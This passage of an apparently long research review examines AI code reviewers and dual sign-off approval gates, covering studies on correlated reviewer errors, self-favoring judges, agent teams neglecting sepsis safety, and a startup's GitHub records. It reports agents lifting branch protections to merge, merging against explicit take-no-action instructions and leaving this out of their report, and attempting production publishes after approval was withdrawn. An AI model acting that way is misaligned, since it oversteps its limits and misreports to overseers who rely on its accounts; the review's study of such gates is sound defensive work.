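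The main comparison allowed two reviews per piece. Claude, reviewing twice in separate new sessions, found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). Claude and GPT-5.4, reviewing once each, found 85 (56.7%). The 14-percentage-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 22, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare the two pairs, the GPT-5.4 pair found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the main comparison, a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as both Claude reviews together. Claude's first review found 56, and its second, taken alone, found no more than 37. The mixed pair may therefore have done better than the two Claude reviews mainly because its second review was stronger.

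There is still some sign that using a different model helps. The correlation between misses, calculated from Song's counts, is about 0.31 for the mixed pair and between 0.36 and 0.49 for the two Claude reviews, depending on which later Claude run supplied the second review. The mixed pair's misses were therefore somewhat less correlated, but still far from independent. Both of its reviewers missed 65 of the 150 errors. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points.

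The benefit may also depend on the type of work. Song scored reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Claude scored 40.7% on code, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On the tutorials, Claude scored 24.5%, compared with 42.1% for GPT-5.4. If this pattern holds elsewhere, an outside model would be most useful for checking specifications, which are closer to tutorials than to code. Song did not test these differences for significance, and each category has only ten pieces.

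A different model is not always a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude did when reviewing its own work in a new session. Outside models also raised false alarms about things they didn't know. Keyword matching linked 187 of their 1,995 false positives to these gaps in knowledge, and in 136 of those the reviewer had said a tool or feature did not exist. Under dual sign-off, each such false alarm could block a sound change.

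When the same reviewer looked again in the same conversation, it scored 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a single review in a new session. This was the only significant difference among the nine comparisons with the single fresh review. A repeat review in the same conversation should not count as a second approval.

### Missing records and unreliable scoring

Song's data have unusually large problems, which Song reports in detail. The 360 same-model sessions have no raw output, only summaries that the coding agent wrote into files. In one run of 30 sessions, 92% of the reported findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so Song excluded the run. Song also excluded 14 outside reviews that had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, because the earlier scoring had counted them as reviews that found nothing.

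These exclusions change the result for the simplest same-model control, reviewing in a new session. With every session included, Claude's F1 score was 28.6% in a new session and 24.5% when it reviewed its work in the original conversation. After the exclusions, the original-conversation score rose to 27.1%, and the difference was no longer significant even before correction for multiple comparisons. A new session is still a sensible precaution, but this experiment doesn't show that it finds more errors.

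The scoring may also have favored the outside models. A program matched each reported error to the planted ones, partly by looking for Korean keywords. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while the other reviewers wrote mostly in Korean, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. The program could also credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying the error. When Song applied the main comparison to published data from another benchmark, the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more errors, which is compatible with no benefit.

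*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how easily a small review experiment can appear to succeed. Kwon tested several versions of an AI review process, running each version three times on each of eight pieces of code with a planted defect. A two-pass process found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a one-pass process. A standard test gave *p* = 0.017, low enough to report as significant.

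That test treated the 24 runs as independent, but they came from only eight pieces of code. A reviewer that finds a defect once will probably find it again, so three runs on the same code give much less information than runs on three different pieces. When Kwon counted each piece of code as one unit, the two-pass process did better on five, worse on none and the same on three. If neither process were better, the probability that all five differences would favor the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. The same recount raised the p-value of another comparison from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon withdrew the claim that the extra pass had improved detection.

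Two other checks further weakened the case. The first scoring method had counted claims in empty answers, so Kwon rebuilt it. Two versions of the process with identical first-pass prompts found the defect in 15 and 20 of 24 runs. That difference was larger than the improvement from the second pass, which was three runs in one version and two in the other. The second pass never lost a defect that the first had found, but eight pieces of code were too few to show that it helped. Kwon had also suggested that the improvement came from showing one model family the other's findings, but withdrew that claim when a version that hid them did no worse.

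Song avoided the clustering mistake by treating each of the 30 pieces of work as one unit, but the results still varied between runs. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 of the same 150 errors in its three runs, so a team that tested its reviewer only once could easily misjudge it.

### When the reviewer rewrites the code

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 medium and hard programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote a program, and then the same model or the other one reviewed it without running it, covering all four combinations of writer and reviewer. Hidden tests determined whether the final program worked.

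| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate before review | Pass rate after review | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

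A different model helped when it was the stronger programmer and hurt when it was the weaker one. Xiang and colleagues note that their design can't separate the effect of the models' order from that of their difference in ability. The difference between the two mixed pairings (89.7% and 82.8%) was not statistically significant.

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it fixed 21 of the 33 that had failed, so it did not make the same errors on every attempt. It may have fixed some of them by solving the problem again rather than by noticing what was wrong. Claude had much less to gain from reviewing its own work because only ten of its programs had failed. Claude alone also scored higher than GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, at about half the cost per problem. A team that can choose its models may therefore gain more from using a better author than from adding a reviewer.

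These reviewers always had to return a finished program, either the original or their own version, rather than approve or reject it, so the results are hard to apply to an approval gate. GPT-5.5 replaced 13 of Claude's working programs with faulty versions. An approver with the same doubts could only have rejected the programs, which would have caused delay but no new defects. A failure to fix a program is also different from a false approval, because the reviewer may have noticed the problem but been unable to solve it.

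A reviewer that edits a change becomes one of its authors. Under dual sign-off, it could no longer count as an approver, and the new revision would need two approvals from others. In the experiment, GPT-5.5 once replaced Claude's correct method for finding a running median with a different one, which failed the tests. Without further review, nobody would have checked the replacement method.

The problems also came with complete and correct descriptions, so nothing like the refund error could occur. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that later versions of the models may give different results, and the ranking of these two models is probably the finding least likely to last.

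### Whether models favor their own work

A model may also judge a change more favorably because the change is its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When code patches appeared to be their own, the models rated them as more correct and less risky, and approved insecure ones more often. The effect on approvals was strongest when the patch appeared as the model's previous turn in the conversation.

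The name on the work seems to matter much less. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four models scored cybersecurity plans under false labels, so that a plan by ChatGPT might carry Claude's name. Over 108 comparisons, seeing its own name on a plan did not change a model's score on average. Hiding the author's name from an approver may therefore achieve little if the approver can still see the conversation that produced the change.

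Some apparent self-preference is a preference for style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's code to DeepSeek's, 63% and 64% of the time. When only one of two solutions included a written description, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. After the researchers put the code into a standard form, no significant self-preference remained. This makes favoritism toward a model's own code less of a concern, but a preference for documented code is still a problem in review because a well-documented change can contain the wrong refund limit.

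Shared reasoning is harder to remove than shared style. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Models gained little from checking their own solutions, and often gained more when a model from another family checked them. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the grader's company. An approver that shares the author's wrong belief can make this mistake even if it doesn't recognize or prefer its own work.

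### Panels with the same blind spots

Giving reviewers different jobs can also make them look for different things. Ganesh and colleagues tried this with 280 security-sensitive programming tasks. One agent wrote the code, and four others reviewed it for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. Each reviewer scored how ready the code was to deploy, and the writer revised it over five rounds. The researchers then checked the results with CodeQL, which searches code for known types of vulnerability.

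The process reduced the overall rate of vulnerabilities by up to half. But in the code that the panel considered deployable, some types of vulnerability became more common over the rounds, including flaws that let attackers redirect visitors to an address of their choosing or insert text into a system's logs. The writer kept reintroducing such flaws, yet the reviewers grew more confident in the code. The reviewers' scores also converged and changed less in later rounds, so a panel that had accepted a flaw was unlikely to object to it later.

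The recurring flaws remained when Ganesh and colleagues assigned three different models to the writing and reviewing roles, in all six possible arrangements. The panels removed many other vulnerabilities, but their approval was little evidence that the code was free of certain flaws that an ordinary scanner could find.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a larger failure during a search for security flaws in widely used software. More than 80 agents, including all ten dedicated reviewers, endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that would have let attackers decrypt protected messages. Another agent compiled the software, tested it, and found that the flaw did not exist. In a different library, the reviewers unanimously dismissed a real flaw.

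The same project offers some support for using a second model family. In work on the file-system library libfuse, a reviewer from another family found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that same-family reviewers had approved. That is a good reason for a team that gets both approvals from one model to try getting one of them from another family. But Agarwal did not have another same-family reviewer check the 19 fixes, so we don't know how many of the three errors one would have found.

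### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Studies of people don't show whether AI approvers also work less carefully when others are involved. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in teams of agents that all ran on one model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below 1,000 dollars per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

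A single agent usually chose more safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's ability, or its behavior when working alone, is therefore a poor predictor of how its copies will behave together.

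The researchers also required each programmer to get a reviewer's approval before finishing a piece of work. They tried using separate reviewers, having programmers review each other and having the manager review the work. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

Transcripts from the sepsis task help explain why. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it would miss patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but for much less of the gap in the news task. Another Claude model classified the behavior. It had to support each judgment with a quotation, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its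 judgments.

This differs somewhat from the loafing seen in people, because each programmer had its own part of the work, and developers often want an agent to stay within its assigned task. Two approvers who both read an entire change might behave differently. The risk is greater when a team splits the approval, for example by asking one agent to check the code and another the tests. Both could do their jobs properly without either checking how much money a customer can collect in a day.

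The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent responsible for the complete system and authorized to change any part of it. This brought teams close to the single-agent level in most cases, though an 8-point gap remained with Claude Opus 4.6 in the news task. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may respond differently. One way to adapt this remedy to an approval gate would be to make one approver explicitly responsible for the outcome and let it stop the release, but not edit the code. In the refund case, that approver would also need the daily limit in writing from the finance department, because a safety document the agent derived from its own specification would repeat the mistake.

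## Experiments on what approvers see and how their decision is enforced

When the data behind a proposed action is wrong, giving two AI approvers separate data sources prevents far more false approvals than running them on separate models. But approvers can judge only what they see at the time, so a harmful action can still run after two sound approvals if something changes in between. The gate therefore has to check the conditions again just before the action runs.

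### Two models or two data sources

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, used a simulation to separate the effect of changing the second approver's model from the effect of changing its data. An AI agent proposed an operation, such as restarting a failed job, deleting a file or granting someone access, which could run only if two AI approvers accepted it. The first approver was always the same model reading the same data. The second was either another run of that model or a different model, and it read either the same data or a separately updated copy. All four pairs judged the same stored proposals with two calls each, so no pair had easier cases or did more checking.

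The simulation covered 48 kinds of operation in 2,880 scenarios. Some scenarios had no fault. In the others, some or all of the data was out of date, an update had only partly gone through, or it was unclear whether an earlier attempt had worked. The hidden change was dangerous in about half of the faulty scenarios and harmless in the rest, so an approver could not do well by rejecting whenever something had changed.

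One operation, changing the structure of a database, requires an approval. Suppose someone withdraws that approval, but the source that the agent and both approvers read still shows it. Two different models can then read the outdated record and agree that the change is allowed. An approver with a current copy would see that the approval had been withdrawn.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe proposals that both approvers accepted in the final test, which used 16 kinds of operation the researchers had set aside.

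| Fault | Same model, same data | Two models, same data | Same model, two sources | Two models, two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own data is out of date | 16.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| The source that agent and approvers share is out of date | 91.5% | 81.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| An update is incomplete | 82.7% | 61.5% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| An earlier attempt may have worked | 95.0% | 86.2% | 61.3% | 55.0% |
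| Every source is out of date | 87.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 41.4% |
| All unsafe proposals | 74.2% | 62.9% | 33.3% | 22.9% |

Adding a second source lowered false approvals by 40.9 percentage points, while adding a second model lowered them by 11.3 points. The second source helped most when the shared one was out of date, but it did little for the same-model pair when both sources were out of date.

Zheng and colleagues built the faults into the data, so changing the data unsurprisingly mattered most. They also decided how often the second source would lag behind. If an approver misreads a correct document, another copy of the document won't help, but a different model might. The experiment therefore supports using a separate source to guard against bad data, but it doesn't show that this works better than a different model for every kind of error. The result does not seem to depend on the particular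 models. When the approvers were simple rule-based programs whose own errors were independent by design, two different approvers accepted 65.9% of unsafe proposals with a shared source and 22.8% with separate sources.

In the refund example, the agent's specification counts as one source together with the code and tests derived from it. The finance department's policy is a second source, unless somebody copied it from the agent's summary.

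### How strongly the errors were correlated

The published figures are enough to calculate the correlation between the approvers' errors, provided that the rates for single approvers and for pairs refer to the same proposals. They do. The final test had 1,920 proposals, of which 849 were unsafe. With the first approver alone, unsafe operations ran in 33.2% of all cases, or about 637. That is 75.0% of 849, which matches the approver's published rate of false approval. The joint-miss formula then gives these correlations:

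| Pair | First approver alone | Second approver alone | Both accept, if independent | Both accept | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same data | 75.0% | 75.4% | 56.6% | 74.2% | 0.95 |
| Two models, same data | 75.0% | 63.6% | 47.7% | 62.9% | 0.73 |
| Same model, two sources | 75.0% | 37.3% | 28.0% | 33.3% | 0.25 |
| Two models, two sources | 75.0% | 25.4% | 19.1% | 22.9% | 0.20 |

Two runs of one model on the same data amounted to little more than one approval. The correlation was lower for two different models, at 0.73, but this is close to 0.76, the highest value their error rates allow. The first model accepted about 99% of the unsafe proposals that the second accepted. The pair did better mainly because the second model was stricter, and that model alone would have done almost as well.

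The same is largely true of the second source. A single approver who read it accepted 37.3% of unsafe proposals, and also requiring the first approver's agreement lowered that only to 33.3%. A team that has a better source may therefore gain more by giving it to its existing approver than by adding another approver who doesn't have it.

The stricter model also rejected 62.8% of safe proposals when it read the second source. With two sources, the pair of two different models safely achieved the goal in 27.5% of all cases, compared with 45.3% for the same-model pair.

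### Where a second source did not help

All the models in the experiment were small enough to run on a laptop. The approvers, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, judged only 54% to 69% of proposals correctly, depending on the data they read. Today's leading models would probably make fewer reasoning errors, but even a perfect reasoner can accept an unsafe proposal if the data makes it look safe.

The advantage of a second source disappeared when Zheng and colleagues tested the approvers on questions about financial documents, because the approvers couldn't interpret the documents' tables. The researchers corrupted some of the tables and let an approver check answers against either the corrupted table or a correct one. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen3-4B accepted 17% of the wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one.

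Tao and Yin (2026) showed in *When Tools Silently Lie* that more capable systems can use a correct source. An AI agent answering questions about public data tables first received a false result from one of its tools, and then a second stage either reviewed the work or started again. With correct data, the review gave the right answer in 47 of 48 attempts and the fresh start in all 48. When the relevant data was still corrupted, both failed every time. The questions had short, structured answers, which made recovery easier than it would be in most software projects.

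Giving better data to the agent that made the proposal is not enough either, and the gate needs the data too. Zheng and colleagues let agents reconsider 192 unsafe proposals after seeing the separate source, and 69.8% were still unsafe.

A gate that receives only verdicts cannot determine whether they rest on separate data. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that a system combining such reports cannot distinguish independent confirmation from several reports of one source. Zheng and colleagues recommend attaching a record of origin and time to every piece of evidence and counting checks with the same origin as one. For the refund code, the gate might record that one approval rests on the agent's specification and the other on the finance department's policy of a certain date, though someone would still have to supply that information correctly.

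### Fixed rules alongside AI judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared a fixed-rule gate with four AI judges on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a gate should block. The fixed-rule gate checked each action against 174 text patterns and did not use a language model.

The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the AI judges missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, close to the 1.3% that both missed. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% if their errors were independent, but both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Judges from different companies were hardly more independent than judges from the same company.

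This is good evidence that mixing rules and AI judges can work better than adding another judge, but Yang did not establish that the errors of the rules and the judges are independent. A statistical test designed to show independence failed, mostly because there was too little data to rule out moderate dependence. The errors overlapped more on a set of risky code from another research team, where the rules and the judges both missed most cases. Nobody in the study adapted actions to get past the gate, so the low correlation is weak evidence about what would happen with a determined attacker.

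Fixed rules also miss dangers that nobody anticipated. The default rules missed 52.9% of the dangers in a set of cloud-computing actions they did not cover. Adding rules for that field improved the gate's score but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A checker's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to a group of checkers.

Yang's results also depended on how to count actions that a judge sent to a person. One judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, and its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. Passing difficult cases to a person adds protection only if someone is there to review them, and a team should account for this when measuring the gate.

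### Specifications that a computer can run

An executable specification states a requirement in a form a computer can test against the code. For the refund system, it could read "Given a customer who has received 400 dollars today, when the customer requests another 200, then the system refuses." If the finance department writes this example, the faulty code fails the test even if the AI approvers accept it. The example is an outside reference because its content doesn't come from the agent.

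Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review without such a reference is circular, since the reviewer can only compare the code with itself and with what the model already knows. In three small experiments, AI models reviewed short programs with planted errors. Claude found every textbook programming error in every attempt, but errors that broke a specialized convention were harder to find. Four models, two of them from the Claude family, each reviewed a program with a medical-coding error five times, and none found it. Another program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude defended the swapped values as the correct rule in all five attempts, while Gemini caught the error every time.

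Executable specifications caught all the planted errors, but Zietsman had written them to target those errors. The comparison therefore shows that stating a rule makes violations easy to detect, not that teams will think to state the right rules. The descriptions in one set of programs had accidentally included the conventions, and Zietsman had to remove them before testing what the reviewer could find without help, which supports the same conclusion.

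If a specification is wrong, code that follows it still passes the tests based on it, as in the refund example. Zietsman puts such errors in a separate category, for which "the pipeline confirms the wrong thing".

Agents also have trouble turning a correct specification into correct checks. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), none of the four coding agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, built faithful checks for more than 63% of 291 tasks. Some checks missed violations, and others rejected valid code because they were stricter than the specification.

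People aren't reliable judges of these checks either. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 programmers short functions with assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of the result. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones made the programmers more confident. Older AI models wrote the assertions, and newer models may make different mistakes. Still, requiring a product owner to approve a page of such assertions may not give much protection.

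Code seems easier to judge from a concrete example of its behavior. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a system that generates several possible programs from a request, finds inputs for which they behave differently, and asks the user which result is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%.

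For refunds, such a system could ask whether a customer who received 400 dollars in the morning may receive another 400 in the afternoon. Someone from finance could answer in seconds without reading any code. But the system would ask only if the possible programs disagree. If it starts from a vague request for refunds "up to 500 dollars", some programs may apply the limit per day and others per request. If it starts from the agent's finished specification, the programs will probably all make the same mistake. Lahiri also points out that only the user can establish whether a specification is correct, so the best time to ask is before the agent has decided how to interpret the request.

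### What human approvers are shown

An approval request may not show why an action is unsafe. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the full invoice records and then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a request that shows only this last step gives the approver no reason to refuse.

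Hossain and colleagues assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four displays. Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests, so each display yielded 120 decisions on safe requests and 120 on unsafe ones.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 seconds |
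| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect of the steps | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, people using that arrangement approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people using the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more, which includes no effect. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

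Volunteers also approved slightly fewer safe requests as the displays became more detailed. Half of all the requests were unsafe, which probably made the volunteers more alert than an engineer who sees a bad change once a month. Even with the best display, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The volunteers decided alone, so the study doesn't show how pairs would perform, but an incomplete request could lead both approvers to make the same mistake. For the refund specification, the display should put the finance department's original words next to the agent's version and state how much one customer could collect in a day. Someone other than the agent has to supply or check that amount, since a confidently worded but wrong summary could mislead both approvers.

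Hossain and colleagues also tested their tracking system as an automatic gate, with no human approver. In 120 runs with each of two small AI agents, the gate reduced unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The gate had complete records of what the agents did, which many real systems lack. When some records were missing and the gate blocked every uncertain case, only 76.7% of the legitimate tasks went through.

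### Changes after approval

Zheng and colleagues also tested their gates on a small web service with a real database. In 36 of the 216 runs for each method, another program changed the database after the last check but before the action. The pairs of AI approvers let through the same 12 unsafe actions whether or not they had a separate source, because every approver had looked before the change.

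A database can close this gap by checking the conditions and making the change in one indivisible step. When it checked all the conditions this way, no unsafe action ran in the 216 runs, and 81.0% of tasks finished safely, compared with 40.7% for the pair of approvers with a separate source. A version that checked only some conditions let nine unsafe actions through in the 36 runs, all because of conditions it did not check, such as a withdrawn approval. The researchers forced the changes to happen at the worst moment, so these figures don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

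This kind of check works well for a condition that someone can state exactly. For example, the payment system could refuse any refund that would take a customer's daily refund total above 500 dollars, even if both approvers had accepted faulty code.

The simplest protection is to cancel an approval whenever anything changes, but this also blocks harmless work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same four researchers, measured how much. A gate that reacted to any change in the system blocked all the actions that were still safe after a harmless change. One that reacted only to a new version of the affected record blocked 80% of them. A gate that checked the safety conditions themselves blocked none, but it let through all five additional hazards that its conditions did not cover. The percentages depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose,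 but the trade-off is general. For code, where a small edit can have effects that nobody has listed, canceling approvals after every new revision is usually worth the extra review.

The gate should also keep its own record of the version an approver saw. In the follow-up, relying on the version number the agent supplied led to unsafe changes in 4.9% of cases, while using the number the system had recorded itself led to none.

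In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found 17 published security notices about approval flaws, all since fixed, in three AI agent products. In 12 cases, the approval did not cover the action that ran. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts it was based on had changed.

A gate that checks each part of an approval separately can release code that no valid approval covers. Suppose the finance manager approves revision 7 of the refund code, then approves revision 8 but later withdraws that second approval. The gate might check whether the manager has an approval in force and whether any approval names the current revision. Both checks pass, but the approval in force is for revision 7 and the one for revision 8 has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro proposes requiring a single approval that meets every condition at the moment of release. For dual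 sign-off, each of the two approvals would have to meet every condition.

Telling an agent to respect approvals does not replace this check. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with an explicit rule about authorization and then changed or withdrew the authorization. When the models were not notified of the change, they mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked it up. In a separate coding test, agents tried 12 times to publish to the production system after their approval had been withdrawn. All 12 attempts succeeded when the system checked only that the code was unchanged, and none did when it also checked the approval. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published to a test system for which they had separate permission, so the check did not stop useful work altogether. It typically added less than a millisecond.

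Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, reached similar conclusions about where to enforce the rule. Three models were instructed to seek approval before dangerous operations but allowed 78.1% of those operations. This figure counts a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that the agent may answer its own request. Jing therefore put the decision in a separate program that the agent could not change.

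Two further safeguards came from faults that Jing found by testing the program. An early version tied an approval to a description of the action instead of the exact file that would run. When the program checked the file itself just before execution, it blocked 90.3% of altered or otherwise invalid approvals, up from 61.3%. Another version sometimes accepted the same approval twice, so Jing made each approval valid for a single use. Design reviews had missed both faults, so a team should test its approval gate with changed files and used approvals before relying on it.

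The complete system, which also used the operating system to restrict what the agent could change, blocked six of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). Jing traced these blocks to folders where the gate allowed work but the operating system did not.

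## Records from teams whose agents write, approve and merge code

An approval on GitHub shows which account accepted which revision and when. If agents use their human colleagues' accounts, the approval doesn't show whether a person examined the change. Over two weeks in October 2026, the London startup Bashi AI made 263 merges into its main code, not counting a bot's routine updates. All of them had an approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71, the only valid approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

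### Checking the rule from the records

Bashi AI's software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos. Manji, the technical lead, studied the 786 pull requests the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Agents appear to have contributed to 657 of them (84%). Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at once. One session coordinated the work and merged finished changes. Another reviewed pull requests from the company's two other engineers and submitted approvals. No agent had its own GitHub account, so each used the login of the person running it.

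Manji checked each merge against the company's rule, which required one approval from another account and a passing test, rather than assuming that GitHub had enforced it. A program retrieved the reviews and test runs for each merge. It checked that another account had approved the final revision before the merge and that no later review or cancellation had overridden that approval. It also checked that, of the required test's runs that started before the merge, the latest had finished successfully before the merge. The program retrieved every test run because GitHub returns only the latest by default, which can hide an earlier failure. The check took about a thousand read-only requests, few enough to repeat on a schedule.

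| Period | Merges | Met the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 (98%) |
| Enforced, main branch only | 263 | 263 (100%) |

During setup, administrators could merge without an approval, and they usually did. The perfect score on the main branch is unsurprising, since GitHub was by then enforcing the same rule. The recalculation was more useful for finding merges that had bypassed that rule.

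### Who made the decision

Manji searched the saved transcripts of agent sessions for commands that approved or merged code and matched those commands to GitHub's records. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. From 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent submitted every approval. About two thirds of the approval commands ran a script that first confirmed that all tests had passed on the current revision.

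Manji had made the decision behind some of the approvals and left others to an agent with instructions to review the change critically. Manji kept no record of which were which, and GitHub's entries are the same for both. The transcripts show that an agent reviewed the code, but not whether Manji read it. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also carried signs of an agent's authorship, so agents had both helped write the change and submitted the approval, while GitHub showed two people.

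The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but they may not have had much more human review. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, but one engineer explained that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post. Manji notes that a person who works this way may share the agents' blind spots. Manji's own sessions had opened 185 of these 192 pull requests, and all the company's agents ran Claude Code, so the same model may often have written the code and drafted the review. A team cannot count its same-model reviews from GitHub's approval record, because the record does not include the model.

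By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. Manji expects an auditor to attribute the approvals to the technical lead, and plans to disclose in the company's SOC 2 documents that agents submitted them.

### Merges that escaped the rule

Agents used Manji's login both to approve code and to change the protection settings. On 25 September, one session extended the approval rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and that session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring it. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. During emergency security work over the next two days, scripts turned off enforcement for administrators before each merge and turned it back on afterwards.

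In the transition period, 18 of the 59 merges did not meet the rule. Fourteen were approved only after the merge, and four were never approved. Manji classifies the suspensions in this period as deliberate exceptions, most of them under a recorded emergency change, so they don't show agents defying the company. But such exceptions are easy to miss later because GitHub displays only the current settings. The company's subscription also did not give Manji's program access to the audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct the exceptions from transcripts and a change log.

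While enforcement was off on 1 October, the merge script was the only remaining safeguard. It read a pull request's summary status instead of the result of the required test, and wrongly recorded four merges as passing. Three had failed the test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge.

In August, an agent merged two pull requests despite written instructions to do research and take no action. Its report did not mention the merges, and the team found out from a routine query. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Technical mechanisms fully enforced only three of them, and 35 existed only as text.

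On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. They were the upper seven in a stack of eight, a chain of changes in which each builds on the one below. One engineer had approved all eight within ten minutes, each with a written review. Starting at the top, the agent merged each of the seven into the one below it, which altered the lower one. When it merged the other six after the first, their approvals therefore applied to older revisions, and tests on the new revisions had not started. Those tests began about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all of them passed.

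GitHub's rules covered only the main and production branches, so they did not stop these merges, which the agent made into working branches. The combined change, with 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, still had to pass the gate before entering the main code. GitHub canceled the earlier approval, the engineer approved the new revision and the test passed before the merge. The company intended to check only the combined change, which is a reasonable design, but the final approver may assume that earlier reviews already covered the parts.

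### Conditions the gate could not read

Just after the study period, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition": each needed a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fixes. The engineer later submitted one of the fixes as a separate change. Similarly, if a finance manager approves the refund code with the comment "approved, provided the limit is per day", the gate counts it as an ordinary approval. An approver can avoid this by requesting changes and approving only after the author has made them.

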